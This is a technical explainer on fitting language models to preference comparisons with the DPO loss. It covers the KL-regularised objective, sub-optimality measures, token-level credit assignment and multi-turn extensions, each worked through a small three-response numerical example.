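# Fitting a language model to preference comparisons with a trajectory-level Bradley-Terry loss, and how far the result is from the best policy

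## Language models as policies, and what it means to be near the best one

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in training a language model. People, or another AI model, compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more responses like those preferred. In the older approach, which uses reinforcement learning, the developer trains a second model to score responses, then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do this without the scoring model. Its method, DPO, fits the language model to the comparisons with a single loss, much as one would fit a classifier. DPO treats the log-probability that the model gives a whole response, measured against a fixed reference model, as that response's reward.

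In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places preference fine-tuning after instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe from the research institute Ai2, used about a million preference pairs at this stage. Lambert also reports that reinforcement learning still outperforms the simpler direct methods, though it is much harder to run and its benefit is hard to quantify. To judge how well a direct method does, we need to define the best policy and measure the distance to it.

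### From tokens to trajectories

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that ends the response. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a given situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

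Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before the $t$-th. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before, and so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and a model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A might open with one token while B and C share a different opening token, with the model giving each opening a probability of 0.5. After the shared opening, it gives 0.6 to the token that leads to B and 0.4 to the one that leads to C, and then only the end token can follow. C's probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and its log-probability is −0.69 − 0.92 = −1.61. Real responses need logarithms in practice because they are much longer. Five hundred tokens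 at a probability of one half each multiply to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, while the sum of the logs is about −347.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, describe text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of step-by-step choice. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and each transition appends that token to the state. The episode ends when the model produces the end-of-sequence token.

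The transition is deterministic, which is unusual in reinforcement learning. In one of Lambert's introductory examples, a thermostat switches a heater on or off but does not control how fast the room warms, so the probability of any sequence of events includes a factor for the physics at every step. In text generation, the corresponding factors all equal 1. Once the prompt is fixed, all the randomness comes from the policy, so anyone who has the model can compute the exact probability of any response.

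The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, use "trajectory" and "response" as synonyms. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, note a further consequence: with known, deterministic transitions the problem is statistically equivalent to a contextual bandit, a one-shot problem in which the learner sees a prompt, picks one whole response and collects one reward. The theory moves freely between the two descriptions. (They fit a single response to a fixed prompt. If a model calls a search engine halfway through, some of the text comes from outside the policy, and the factors for that text are no longer 1.)

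### Rewards, and the comparisons they generate

Suppose each response has a true reward $r(x,y)$, which measures how good it is. This reward can be a sum of rewards for single tokens, but a judge who reads only finished responses reacts to the total. For the three responses above, let the true rewards be 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. The reference model therefore gives the highest probability to the worst of the three.

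Nobody observes these numbers. Developers observe comparisons, and the usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, under which response $y$ beats response $y'$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the model in 1952, and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s. Chess ratings use the same formula, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. In the example, C beats A 88% of the time. C beats B 73% of the time, and B beats A equally often, because the reward gap is 1 in both cases.

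The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to all three rewards leaves every comparison probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level. Comparisons can reveal the size of a gap, but only if they sometimes disagree. If C beat A every time, a larger gap would always fit the data better, so no finite gap would fit best. Because A wins 12% of the comparisons, the best-fitting gap is 2.

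The Bradley-Terry model is a fairly strong assumption about judges because it requires the odds to multiply. If judges favour C over B at about 2.7 to 1 and B over A at about 2.7 to 1, they must favour C over A at about 7.4 to 1. A group of annotators with different tastes may not satisfy this, even if each of them follows the model.

### The objective

If reward were all that counted, the best policy would always answer C. Developers rarely want that, because in practice they have only an estimate of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues, in the DPO paper, give two reasons for holding the policy near its starting point. The estimate is accurate only for responses like those in the data, and without a restraint the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The starting point is the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning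 on example responses. The restraint is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from it, which gives the KL-regularised objective:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Both averages run over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy $\pi$. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on responses that are rare under the reference. Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, the divergence between whole responses is the sum over positions of the expected divergences between next-token distributions. The objective subtracts $\beta$ units of reward for each unit of divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy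 closer to the reference.

The penalty is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference. So the optimum only reweights responses the reference can already produce, as Kang (2026) points out in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*. A language model rarely gives any token a probability of exactly zero, but a whole response that it can produce may still be extremely unlikely, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. How well the data represent such responses (their coverage) matters a great deal.

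Developers have traditionally pursued this objective in two stages. First they sample pairs of responses from the reference policy, collect judgements, and fit a reward model, typically a copy of the language model that outputs a single number. They fit it by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(\text{score of winner} - \text{score of loser})$, which is the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. Then they optimise the policy by reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), where the reward for each response is its score minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The second stage is more laborious because the developer has to keep sampling from the language model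 throughout training.

### Two ways to measure the gap

With $\beta = 1$ in the example, the policy that maximises the objective gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The derivation of the loss starts from the formula for these probabilities. The table compares this policy with the reference policy and with a policy that always answers C.

| Policy | A, B, C | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective | Regularised sub-optimality |
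|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Optimal | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Always C | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The last column gives the first measure of the gap, the regularised sub-optimality of a fitted policy $\hat\pi$. This is $J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi)$, where $\pi^*_\beta$ is the optimal policy for the penalised objective. By this measure, the untrained reference policy is closer to optimal than the policy that always gives the best answer, C, because always answering C raises the reward by only 1.3 but incurs a divergence penalty of 1.61.

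Unregularised sub-optimality ignores the penalty and compares expected rewards. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) defines it as $J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi)$, where $J$ is the expected reward, $\hat\pi$ is the policy being evaluated and $\pi$ is any comparison policy. The reference policy has a sub-optimality of 1.3 against "always C". *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) uses the regularised optimum as the comparison policy, which reduces the reference policy's sub-optimality to 0.65. Sub-optimality can then be negative, as it is for "always C" (−0.65), which has a higher expected reward than the regularised optimum. Readers therefore need to know the objective and the comparison policy to interpret a bound on sub-optimality.

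The regularised gap in value equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*_\beta)$, a distance between probability distributions over responses, which makes it convenient for theory. Kang derives this for whole responses, and Liu (2026) states the step-by-step form in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. The identity can be checked on the "always C" row, where the divergence of a policy that always answers C from one that answers C with probability 0.53 is −log 0.53, or 0.64.

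Someone who cares about reward alone can still use a regularised bound, provided $\beta$ is small. For any comparison policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

To see this, write each policy's expected reward as its objective plus its penalty. The comparison policy's objective cannot exceed the optimum, and the fitted policy's penalty is subtracted, so dropping it only loosens the bound. If the comparison policy always answers C, the extra term is 1.61 at $\beta = 1$, which makes the bound too loose to be of much use when rewards run from 0 to 2. At $\beta = 0.1$ the term is 0.16, and the regularised optimum also answers C more than 99.9% of the time.

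How small $\beta$ must be depends on the reference policy. For a uniform reference, Liu bounds the gap in reward between the regularised and unregularised optima by $\beta H \log|\mathcal{A}|$, where $H$ is roughly the length of a trajectory and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. With 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the multiplier on $\beta$ is about 2,300, so an accuracy of 0.1 in reward would need a $\beta$ near 0.00004. A trained language model is a much better reference. If it produces a top-reward response once in a million draws, the multiplier is log 1,000,000, or about 14, and a $\beta$ of 0.007 is enough for the same accuracy.

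Shrinking $\beta$ increases the amount of data needed. In the setting Liu studies, where the learner knows the rewards and can sample any transition, the number of samples needed for a regularised sub-optimality of $\epsilon$ grows like $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ while $\epsilon$ is below $\beta$, and like $1/\epsilon^2$ once $\beta$ is below $\epsilon$. A $\beta$ chosen only to approximate the unregularised optimum falls in the second regime, so the faster rate no longer applies. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, find the same kind of switch in a simpler problem with no prompts. They warn that an algorithm with excellent regularised guarantees under a strong penalty may do poorly on plain reward. Neither result directly concerns preference data, but there is little reason to expect better results from comparisons, which carry less information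 than rewards.

Kang considers the more modest goal of identifying only the best response. Suppose a fit recovers rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, with gaps half their true size. It still ranks C first, so someone who uses the scores only to select the best response will choose correctly. However, the policy it implies gives the responses probabilities of 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35, and its regularised sub-optimality is 0.08. Kang proves that, when the best response leads its rivals by a fixed margin, the number of comparisons needed to find it grows only like $\log(1/\epsilon)$, whereas in earlier guarantees for the whole policy the number grows like $1/\epsilon$. Much of what follows concerns the harder goal of getting the whole policy right, since a deployed language model usually samples from its whole distribution.

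In the example, the rewards and the optimum are known, but a developer has only a reference model and a file of prompts, each with a winning and a losing response. How can the developer fit the policy from those comparisons alone, without first estimating the reward? And what does a low loss on them prove about the policy's distance from the best one?

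## Deriving the loss from the reward model

The regularised objective has an exact solution, and the loss follows from it in a few lines of algebra. Rafailov and colleagues derive it in the DPO paper, and Lambert goes through the steps line by line in *Lecture 6*. We can check each step by hand with the three-response example, where the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1.

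### From the objective to the loss

For a single prompt, put the reward and the penalty under one average (without the arguments $x$ and $y$, to keep the line short):

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}\right].$$

The last expression looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the quantity in the denominator. It isn't quite one, because the denominator does not sum to 1 over responses. In the example its three values are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which are the reference probabilities multiplied by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^2$, and they sum to 2.79. This sum is the normaliser, or partition function:

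$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by it gives a proper probability distribution,

$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and the objective becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta).$$

The policy has no influence on the first term. The second is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*_\beta$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*_\beta$ is the optimal policy. Dividing 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48 by 2.79 gives 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, the optimal probabilities in the earlier table, and the optimal value is log 2.79, or 1.03. The same line also proves the earlier identity for regularised sub-optimality. (All this supposes that the policy can be any distribution over responses, which a real network may not manage.)

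A developer cannot use the formula for $\pi^*_\beta$ directly. The rewards are unknown, and even with a good estimate of them the normaliser is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 200 tokens, that sum has $10^{1000}$ terms. What makes DPO possible is running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

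$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The log-ratios of A, B and C are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Adding log 2.79 to each recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2. Two language models are enough to compute the first term, and the second, though unknown, is the same for every response to the prompt. It therefore drops out of the difference between two responses:

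$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}.$$

For C against A this is 0.97 + 1.03 = 2, the true gap, and the Bradley-Terry model turns it into a win probability of $\sigma(2)$, or 88%. So the optimal policy and the reference policy together determine how often each response beats each other one, and the reward no longer appears. The developer does not have the optimal policy, but can put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and look for the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed comparisons most likely. This policy gives every response an implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. With $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser, the loss is

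$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This is the loss used to fit a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. Training usually starts from the reference policy, where all implicit rewards are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, or 0.69. Under the optimal policy, the loss is 0.13 when C beats A and 2.13 when A beats C. C's true win rate is 88%, so the expected loss is 0.37, which is the lowest any policy can achieve on comparisons of these two responses. The same substitution works for ranked lists under the Plackett-Luce model.

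The cancellation requires two responses to the same prompt. When a method learns from single judged responses, as in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024), the term that depends on the prompt stays in the loss, and the developer has to learn it as a separate function.

### Rewards up to a shift for each prompt

Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the rewards, and the unknown shift can differ from prompt to prompt because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some function $f(x)$ of the prompt, and they show that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal policy. In the formula for $\pi^*_\beta$, the shift multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so it cancels and the policy is unchanged.

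They also prove that if the reference gives every response some probability, each set of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that is a log-ratio between a policy and the reference. It is the reward whose normaliser equals 1. In the example, its values are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, and 0.5$e^{-1.03}$ + 0.3$e^{-0.03}$ + 0.2$e^{0.97}$ is 1 after rounding. So a reward written as a log-ratio can represent any pattern of Bradley-Terry preferences, at least if the policy has unlimited flexibility.

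If the trained model is reused as a reward model, its implicit rewards can't be compared across prompts, for example to find questions that the model answers badly. Suppose a second prompt has the same reference probabilities but much better responses, with rewards of 10, 11 and 12. A perfect fit gives these responses the same implicit rewards as the first prompt's responses. An implicit reward of 0.97 is therefore evidence that a response is better than the alternatives to that prompt, but not that it is good.

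### The gradient

Let $u$ be the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-(1-\sigma(u))$, which equals $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference policy is frozen, so only the trainable log-probabilities contribute to the derivative of $u$. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

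A training step moves against the gradient. It pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, with a weight equal to the probability that the current implicit rewards give to the wrong outcome. At the start every pair has a weight of one half. A pair that the model already orders correctly by a gap of 2 has a weight of 0.12, and a pair that it orders wrongly by the same gap has a weight of 0.88. (An appendix to the DPO paper has the two responses exchanged inside the sigmoid, which would give the most weight to the pairs already in the right order. The formula in the paper's main text is correct.)

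Suppose the policy is a table with one adjustable logit per response, and we take a step of size 1 on a single pair in which C beat A. The update adds 0.5 to C's logit, subtracts 0.5 from A's and leaves B's unchanged. The probabilities of A, B and C go from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35. B's probability rises slightly, even though it wasn't in the pair, because A's falls by more than C's rises. The implicit gap between C and A is now 1, and the weight on the next such pair falls to 0.27. In a real network the responses share parameters, so a step on one pair also changes the probabilities of many responses outside the pair, and these changes are much harder to predict.

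The updates cancel on average when the gap reaches 2, the correct value. At that gap, the 88% of comparisons that C wins each have weight 0.12, and the 12% that it loses each have weight 0.88. If C won every comparison, the weight would shrink but never reach zero, so the gap would keep growing for as long as training continued.

The weighting also makes the fit sensitive to labelling mistakes. If the model prefers one response by an implicit reward gap of 5, a mislabelled pair has about 150 times the weight of a correctly labelled one. Removing the weight is worse, though. Rafailov and colleagues tried raising the winner's likelihood and lowering the loser's without it, and found that this can make the language model degenerate. That is not very surprising, because a log-probability has no lower limit, so without the weight training can keep lowering the loser's indefinitely.

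$\beta$ enters the gradient twice, as a multiplier on the step and inside the weight. A small $\beta$ lets the policy move far from the reference because the weight falls slowly as the difference in log-ratios grows. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight on a C-over-A pair falls to 0.12 only when the difference reaches 20, where the odds of C against A are about 500 million times what they were under the reference.

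### Down to tokens

The derivation so far treats a response as a single choice, and the loss contains only the sum of the response's token log-ratios. Starting the same derivation from individual tokens shows what each term of that sum means.

Let $s_h$ be the prompt plus the tokens before step $h$, and $a_h$ the token chosen there. Give each possible next token a score $f(s,a)$, and let the policy reweight the reference by these scores:

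$$\pi_f(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(f(s,a)-V_f(s))/\beta}, \qquad V_f(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{f(s,a)/\beta}.$$

$V_f(s)$ is the normaliser for one step, on the scale of rewards. Any policy has this form for some $f$, provided it gives no probability to tokens the reference excludes. If the scores are right, each one equals the token's own reward plus the value of the text it leads to:

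$$f(s_h,a_h) = r(s_h,a_h) + V_f(s_{h+1}).$$

This is the soft Bellman equation, the KL-regularised version of the standard consistency condition in reinforcement learning. It is called "soft" because a log-sum replaces the usual maximum over actions. The Bellman error, $\delta_h$, is the left side minus the right.

Now add up the token log-ratios. Each is $\beta\log(\pi_f/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = f(s_h,a_h) - V_f(s_h)$, which equals $r(s_h,a_h) + V_f(s_{h+1}) - V_f(s_h) + \delta_h$. The value after one token is the value before the next, so it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the sum telescopes. The value after the end token is zero. What remains, for a whole response $\tau$ with total reward $r(\tau)$, is the identity that Xie and colleagues derive as a step towards their exploration method:

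$$\beta\log\pi_f(\tau) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau) = r(\tau) + \sum_{h}\delta_h - V_f(s_1).$$

For the optimal policy, every Bellman error is zero, and the log-ratio equals the reward minus the prompt's value $V^*(s_1)$, which is $\beta\log Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues derive the same result in a slightly different way in *From r to Q*.

In the example, B and C share an opening token, after which the reference continues to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4. If the whole reward arrives on the token that completes the answer, the value is log(0.6$e^1$ + 0.4$e^2$) = 1.52 after the shared opening and log(0.5$e^0$ + 0.5$e^{1.52}$) = 1.03 at the prompt.

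| Token | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log-ratio | Reward on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of A | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 | 0 |
| Opening shared by B and C | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Continuation to B | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.52 | 1 |
| Continuation to C | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 2 |

C's two log-ratios sum to 0.97 and B's to −0.03, as they should. A single token's log-ratio is not its reward. The shared opening has no reward of its own but has a log-ratio of 0.50, because it raises the value from 1.03 to 1.52. The token that completes B has a reward of 1 but a negative log-ratio, because B is worse than what one could expect at that point. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called an advantage, and it measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's prospects just before it.

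Moving reward from one token to another does not change these numbers as long as each response's total stays the same. If the shared opening gains a reward of 1 and both continuations lose 1, all four log-ratios stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues use this to show that token-level log-ratios can reproduce the preferences of any token-by-token reward. They require both responses to start from the same prompt and run to the end. If the developer cuts a response short, the value of its last state stays in the sum and mixes with the reward.

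### How much credit a single token gets

In the ideal fit, DPO identifies which tokens made a response good, in the sense that it recovers their advantages. But the loss depends only on each response's total log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, and quite different token-level policies can have the same totals on the responses in the data. Fitting the data therefore doesn't guarantee that DPO identifies the right tokens.

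Suppose the data compare only A with C, not B. The optimal policy, with log-ratios of 0.50 and 0.48 on C's two tokens, fits these comparisons exactly. So does a policy that raises the probability of the opening shared by B and C to 0.88 and leaves the probability of then continuing to C at the reference's 0.4. Its log-ratios are 0.57 and 0, so the token that separates C from B gets no credit. A third policy raises the opening's probability to 0.75 and then always continues to C, with log-ratios of 0.40 and 0.92. All three policies have an implicit gap of 2 between C and A, and therefore the same loss. In terms of the identity, the Bellman errors of the second and third policies add up to the same total on A as on C. The policies' losses can differ only on comparisons that include B. In real data, no two responses branch at every token, so how credit is split between tokens depends on how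 the network generalises.

There is little direct evidence that networks generalise well here. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and inserted two errors, a salary of 250k in place of 38k and a management position in place of an entry-level one. The token log-ratios changed mainly at the two errors. This is consistent with good credit assignment, but the demonstration is qualitative and covers only a handful of posts. Rafailov and colleagues call for a larger study.

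Their second result is less direct but quantitative. If the log-ratios are advantages, the log-probability of a partial response under the fitted policy already includes the value of continuing from there, so searching for likely text is a search for high regularised reward. They ran beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the most likely ones. With five beams, it raised the win rate against the preferred summaries in the data by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 test prompts. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. This fits the theory near the data, but it also suggests that the token values become unreliable when the search selects too strongly for high values.

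*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) uses the token log-ratios of a DPO-trained model as estimates of token rewards. Its theorem assumes that the response's reward is a linear combination of token rewards. This assumption is mild because any reward can be decomposed this way in many ways, but that also means the assumption does not guarantee that the estimated token rewards are the true ones.

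### A preference model for tokens

Another approach is to change the assumption about preferences. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, point out that earlier token-level variants of DPO, such as TDPO and TIS-DPO, still apply the Bradley-Terry model to whole responses and only redistribute the signal among tokens. They apply it to tokens instead. At each position $t$, the winner's token beats the loser's with probability

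$$\sigma\big(S(s^w_t,a^w_t) - S(s^l_t,a^l_t)\big),$$

where $S$ is a score for choosing a token after a given prefix. No annotator ever compares tokens, so the method derives a comparison at every position from the one label on the pair.

This brings back the problem that pairing had solved, because once the two responses differ, their prefixes differ too and the normalisers no longer cancel. The token loss therefore needs a correction for the values of the two prefixes. One version, TBPO-Q, estimates the correction with a small extra network on top of the language model. The other, TBPO-A, replaces the normaliser with a KL divergence that can be estimated from the two policies. The correction gives a token less of the credit if the winning response was already ahead before that token.

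Llama 3 8B averaged 70.5 across six standard benchmarks with TBPO-A and 70.4 with TBPO-Q, compared with 66.2 with DPO and 67.9 with TDPO, the best of the earlier token-level methods. The margin was smaller for Mistral 7B, which averaged 61.0 with TBPO-Q and 59.3 with DPO. The trained models did improve, but this does not show that the token-level preference model is right, and there are reasons to doubt that it is.

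The model computes the probability that one response beats another by multiplying the probabilities that each of its tokens beats the other response's token at the same position. If a response's token has a 70% chance of winning at each of two positions, the response has a 49% chance of winning and a 9% chance of losing. In the remaining 42% of cases, each response wins one position, which a single label on the pair cannot record. Because the loss compares tokens by position, one extra word at the start of a response puts every later token opposite an unrelated one. The loss also ignores whatever the longer response contains after the shorter one has ended.

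The method also has a different target, which matters more for optimality. Its theorem is that, with enough capacity, the fit recovers the policy that makes the best choice at each step assuming the reference policy writes the rest. The target of the trajectory loss is the policy whose later choices are optimal too. The difference is small in the running example (0.20, 0.29 and 0.52 instead of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53), but it can be large when good continuations are rare. Suppose two openings are equally likely under the reference policy, and $\beta = 0.1$. The first always leads to a reward of 1. The second leads to a reward of 2 if the model continues well, which the reference policy does one time in ten, and to 0 otherwise. The trajectory-level optimum picks the second opening more than 99.9% of the time, because it will also continue well. The token-level target picks the first opening more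 than 99.9% of the time, because the second has an average reward of only 0.2 under the reference policy.

### Random transitions and multi-turn losses

The telescoping relied on one more fact, that the next state follows with certainty from the current text and the chosen token. If a tool or a user writes part of the transcript, it no longer does. The Bellman equation then contains the average value over everything that might come back, while the transcript contains the one thing that did come back. The two do not cancel. For the optimal policy, counting only the text that the model itself wrote,

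$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} = r(\tau) - V^*(s_1) - \sum_{h}\Big(V^*(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{h+1})\mid s_h,a_h\big]\Big).$$

Here a step is one turn. Each term in the last sum measures how much better, by chance, the tool's output or the user's reply was than average. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, isolate this term and bound it by a multiple of the standard deviation that the environment contributes. Xie and colleagues restrict their results to deterministic transitions for this reason, and *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) does the same when it extends DPO to sequential problems.

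More data does not remove the problem, even though luck averages to zero over many transcripts, because the sigmoid is not linear. Suppose a model can answer a question directly, for a reward of 1, or search the web first. A quarter of searches return a useful page, which leads to a reward of 4, and the rest lead to a reward of 0. Both options have an average reward of 1. If the reference policy chooses each option half the time, the optimal policy does too, at any $\beta$.

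A lucky search beats a direct answer 95% of the time and an unlucky one beats it 27% of the time, so searching wins 44% of comparisons overall. The model's own tokens are the same in both kinds of search, so both have the same implicit reward under the trajectory loss, and the best fit matches the overall 44% win rate. The fitted policy searches with probability 0.44 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.08 at $\beta = 0.1$. Searching is as good as answering directly on average, but the policy learns to avoid it because it usually loses and a win by 3 points counts for hardly more than a narrower win would.

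Including the search results in the loss, as though the model had written them, causes the opposite error. Training can then account for the lucky wins by raising the probability that the model assigns to useful pages. If the reference model predicts useful pages at their true rate, the fitted policy at $\beta = 1$ searches 84% of the time, as if it could choose what the search engine returns. Xiong and colleagues report that existing multi-turn work treated external messages as the model's own text.

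The paper's own loss, M-DPO, leaves out the external tokens and sums the log-ratios over the model's turns. The published formula swaps the winner and the loser inside the sigmoid, so an implementer should not copy it as it stands. The paper states that the loss is correct only if the environment is deterministic. This holds in its application, where the model writes code to solve mathematics problems and the same code gives the same output. Training a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Gemma model this way raised accuracy from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set. These gains cannot be attributed to the loss alone, because new comparisons were also collected during training.

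For random environments, they suggest estimating the luck term and adding it as a margin inside the sigmoid. In the search example, the margin is +3 for a useful page and −1 for a useless one. With these margins, a policy that searches half the time predicts both win rates correctly. However, the margin requires a separate network to estimate values, which they concede makes the distinction between direct methods and ordinary reinforcement learning less clear. They leave the algorithm to future work.

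Ordinary chat data often avoid the difficulty. If both responses follow the same conversation and differ only in the final reply, the earlier user turns belong to the prompt and the model generates everything after the prompt, so the single-turn derivation applies unchanged. But the loss accounts for a reply's effect on the user's next message only if the annotator took that effect into account.

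Several methods compare longer conversations by changing the objective. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) replaces the penalty on the policy with one on its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each combination of state and action. The environment's probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel, and the normaliser no longer depends on the state. The normaliser still appears once per turn, so it cancels only if both conversations have the same number of turns, and the method therefore normalises for length. The resulting loss gives earlier turns more weight. With a discount factor of 0.9 and five turns, the first turn has weight 1, the third 0.54 and the last 0.16. *SDPO* (2025), a method for agents in social dialogues, instead compares segments of equal length from the two conversations, chosen around the turn where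 the worse one went wrong. Neither method removes the effect of luck, because the closed-form solution behind both adjusts visit frequencies as if the policy fully controlled them, but no policy can change how often a search engine finds a useful page.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) does not use the substitution. Its algorithm, MTPO, estimates how much each choice raises the chance that the whole conversation is preferred to one from another policy, then improves the policy state by state. MTPO has a proof for the multi-turn problem, but it requires the value estimates that DPO had made unnecessary.

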